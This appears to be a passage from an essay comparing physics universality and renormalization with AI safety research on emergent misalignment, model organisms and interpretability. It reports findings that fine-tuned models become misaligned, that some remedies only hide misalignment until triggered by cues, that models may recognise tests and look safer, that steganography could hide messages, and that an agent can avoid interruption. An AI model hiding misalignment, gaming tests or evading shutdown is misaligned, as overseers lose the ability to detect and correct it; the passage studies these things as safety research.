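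Li and colleagues also have the best candidate for a shared number. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 means a perfectly consistent ordering. The distance measure is useful because it predicts where misbehaviour will appear from the original model alone. But they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker.

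A common mechanism would be better still. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned by different datasets shared almost the same internal direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical). Li and colleagues confirmed this for advice datasets, with a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial data in one model. But the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

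Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can be misaligned in quite different ways, so the rate is a poor order parameter. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave similar rates of 27%, 35% and 27%. But Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's questions, and the two members of a pair typically differed by 0.28 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Repeated measurements of one model differed by 0.07.

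### When a behaviour starts

Many safety questions are about where a threshold lies. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model wants to know how long training can continue before the model goes wrong. This is like asking for a magnet's critical temperature, which universality does not determine. Even a successful universality argument might therefore not answer the developer's question.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning, which lasted 40 steps, and looked for the last copy that showed no significant misalignment:

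| Model trained on insecure code | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second run | 28 | 87% |

The threshold varies more than threefold between models, and twofold between two runs of Qwen3-235B that differ only in their random seed. In all these cases, the models learn most of the task before they become misaligned, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. But this pattern broke down when they switched to medical advice. Misalignment appeared after 39% of training on average, and they could never avoid it while keeping 90% of task performance. A developer who relied on the results for code would have stopped far too late.

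### Added capability as a relevant variable

In a magnet, a relevant detail can be too small to notice at short distances and still determine what happens at long ones. Capability could act the same way in AI systems. A difference between a small model and a large one might have no effect on the toy problem but grow until it controls the behaviour that matters.

In the insecure-code experiments, none of the tested models with up to 120 billion parameters became misaligned in both runs, but the larger Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 did. A researcher who tested only the smaller models might reasonably have concluded that the effect was unreliable and been falsely reassured about the larger ones.

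It is unclear whether size itself is the relevant variable. The correlation that Schreiber and Goldstein found depends mainly on the few largest models, and the two newest models that Domingues and colleagues studied were the least susceptible. Better initial training might protect newer models, or the fine-tuning might affect them less. The ability to recognize a test also grows with capability, and it could make a large model look safer than a small one.

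Physicists can account for a relevant detail because they know the exponent that sets how fast its effect grows at larger scales. They can estimate, for example, when an XY magnet with a slightly preferred axis will start to behave like an Ising magnet. Alignment researchers have no such exponent for how a detail's effect grows with capability. Hyperparameter transfer comes closest, but it carries over only training settings from small models to large ones.

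### Rare behaviour

A toy model can match its target on average and still give a poor idea of the target's worst behaviour. The model with two features and one neuron has a very low loss at p = 0.01, but on the one input in 10,000 that contains both features, it gets both wrong. If the two features have equal strength, it outputs nothing.

Universality works better for typical events than for rare ones. For example, sums of the waiting times between clicks of a Geiger counter approach a bell curve. For a sum of 16 waits, the bell curve gives a chance of one in 3.5 million of exceeding the mean by five standard deviations, but the true chance is about one in 15,000. With 1,024 waits, the bell curve's estimate of this chance is still too low by a factor of about three, although the curve describes the middle of the distribution well. A safety argument based on such a limit would underestimate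 the chance of the rare events it was meant to rule out.

Sampling can also miss rare harmful answers. Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 answers from each model. Even if those answers were independent and none were harmful, the true rate could be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day could give 4,000 harmful answers daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million answers, none of them harmful. The test prompts would also have to resemble the ones that users send.

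Remedies for emergent misalignment might not hold up, especially if someone is looking for a way to trigger the behaviour. Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that some remedies only hide the misalignment, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains cues from its training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial prompts to a version of Qwen3-235B whose training they had stopped early, it behaved much like the fully trained one.

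### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues think renormalization could help fill the last row of the table, the bound on neglected details. Through their research programme, scale-aware interpretability, they aim to build tools that simplify a trained network step by step and bound how much the discarded parts could matter. They have not yet built such a tool for a large model.

They distinguish two kinds of renormalization. Implicit renormalization is the way a network organizes information by itself. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which settles the overall composition of a picture while the noise level is high and fills in textures later, so the noise level acts as a scale. Explicit renormalization is something researchers do to a trained network, for example by changing the number of features in a sparse autoencoder. They want explicit renormalization to respect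 the implicit kind, so that a tool's finest features match the finest structure the network has learned.

A method of this kind would start with a set of features, a scale that separates coarse from fine, and a quantity to preserve, such as the score on a test for deception. It would return a smaller set of features ranked by importance, and guarantee that changes confined to the discarded features could not shift the chosen quantity by more than ε. This property is called separation of scales.

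The guarantee is hard to get because most networks have no obvious reason to damp small disturbances. If each layer can at most double a disturbance, a worst-case bound for 30 layers allows it to grow by a factor of about a billion, which makes the bound useless. In a magnet near its critical point, each round of renormalization shrinks most details. Greenspan and colleagues would need a way to simplify networks so that the discarded parts shrink similarly. They would accept a probabilistic guarantee at first, which would give less protection against someone searching for the exception.

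Unlike the atoms in a magnet, a network might also use fine detail to carry information. Greenspan and colleagues mention steganography, in which a model hides a message in words that look random. An averaging procedure would discard those words as noise.

Greenspan and colleagues doubt that neural networks have the fixed points that universality requires. They don't know how close to a fixed point a network would have to be to belong to that point's universality class, or whether further training would move the network away. They expect that simplifying a network without choosing where to stop would end in meaningless noise, and that even a good simplified description might need very many features.

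This does not defeat the programme, because separation of scales does not require universality. A bound for one network could hold even if no other network behaved like it. It would justify trusting a simplified description of that network, which is what an auditor needs, but it would not justify drawing conclusions about that network from a gridworld or a model organism. Greenspan and colleagues propose starting with toy models in which they can check the guarantee. This raises the problem of transfer again, because a method that separates scales in a toy model may not do so in a large network.

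### The case for toy models anyway

Peierls showed with his two-dimensional magnet that a toy model can refute a general claim without resembling any real system. Betley's experiment showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change much more than its behavior on that task, contrary to what many people had assumed. The off-switch grid likewise shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid interruption without being given a wish to survive. Neither result shows how common the problem is, but both give researchers something specific to look for. The stated aim of *AI Safety Gridworlds* was to make discussion of safety problems more concrete, which did not require a universality argument.

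Toy models also come with known answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses model organisms because, when a model misbehaves naturally, researchers often don't know what it has learned and cannot control the other factors. Testing whether an interpretability tool can find a hidden behaviour requires at least some cases where researchers already know what is hidden.

A behaviour planted in a model may be easier to find than a natural one. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 small models and three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. How well the tools for finding the habits worked still depended strongly on the training method. The tools often did worse when the habit was mixed into the model's ordinary training, which is more realistic,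 and much worse when the model had picked up the habit by imitating another model. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current model organisms are doubtful stand-ins for natural misbehaviour.

A tool that fails on an easy planted case may still work on a natural one, because the failure might reflect damage from training and not a weakness in the tool. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, and that some of the damaged models were harder to interpret. Among 19 of Szablewski's models, the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words, worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

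Interpretability researchers draw different conclusions from this record. Greenspan and colleagues think it is worth repeating the path from a hypothesis about superposition, through a toy model, to a working tool. DeepMind's team decided that the resulting tool did not justify the effort they were putting into it. Both positions are reasonable, because the toy model gave researchers good ideas but was a poor predictor of how well the tool would perform. They disagree mostly about how much such ideas are worth when researchers could spend the time on large models directly.

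Wang and colleagues suggest making model organisms more realistic. They check each one for general ability and natural-looking output as well as the planted behaviour, and they average its weights with those of the original model to undo some of the damage. This is sensible, but physicists could trust the lattice gas's critical exponents without making it more like xenon, because they knew from renormalization which differences they could ignore. Alignment researchers have no similar result, so they have to guess which features of the target might matter and reproduce all of them in their models.
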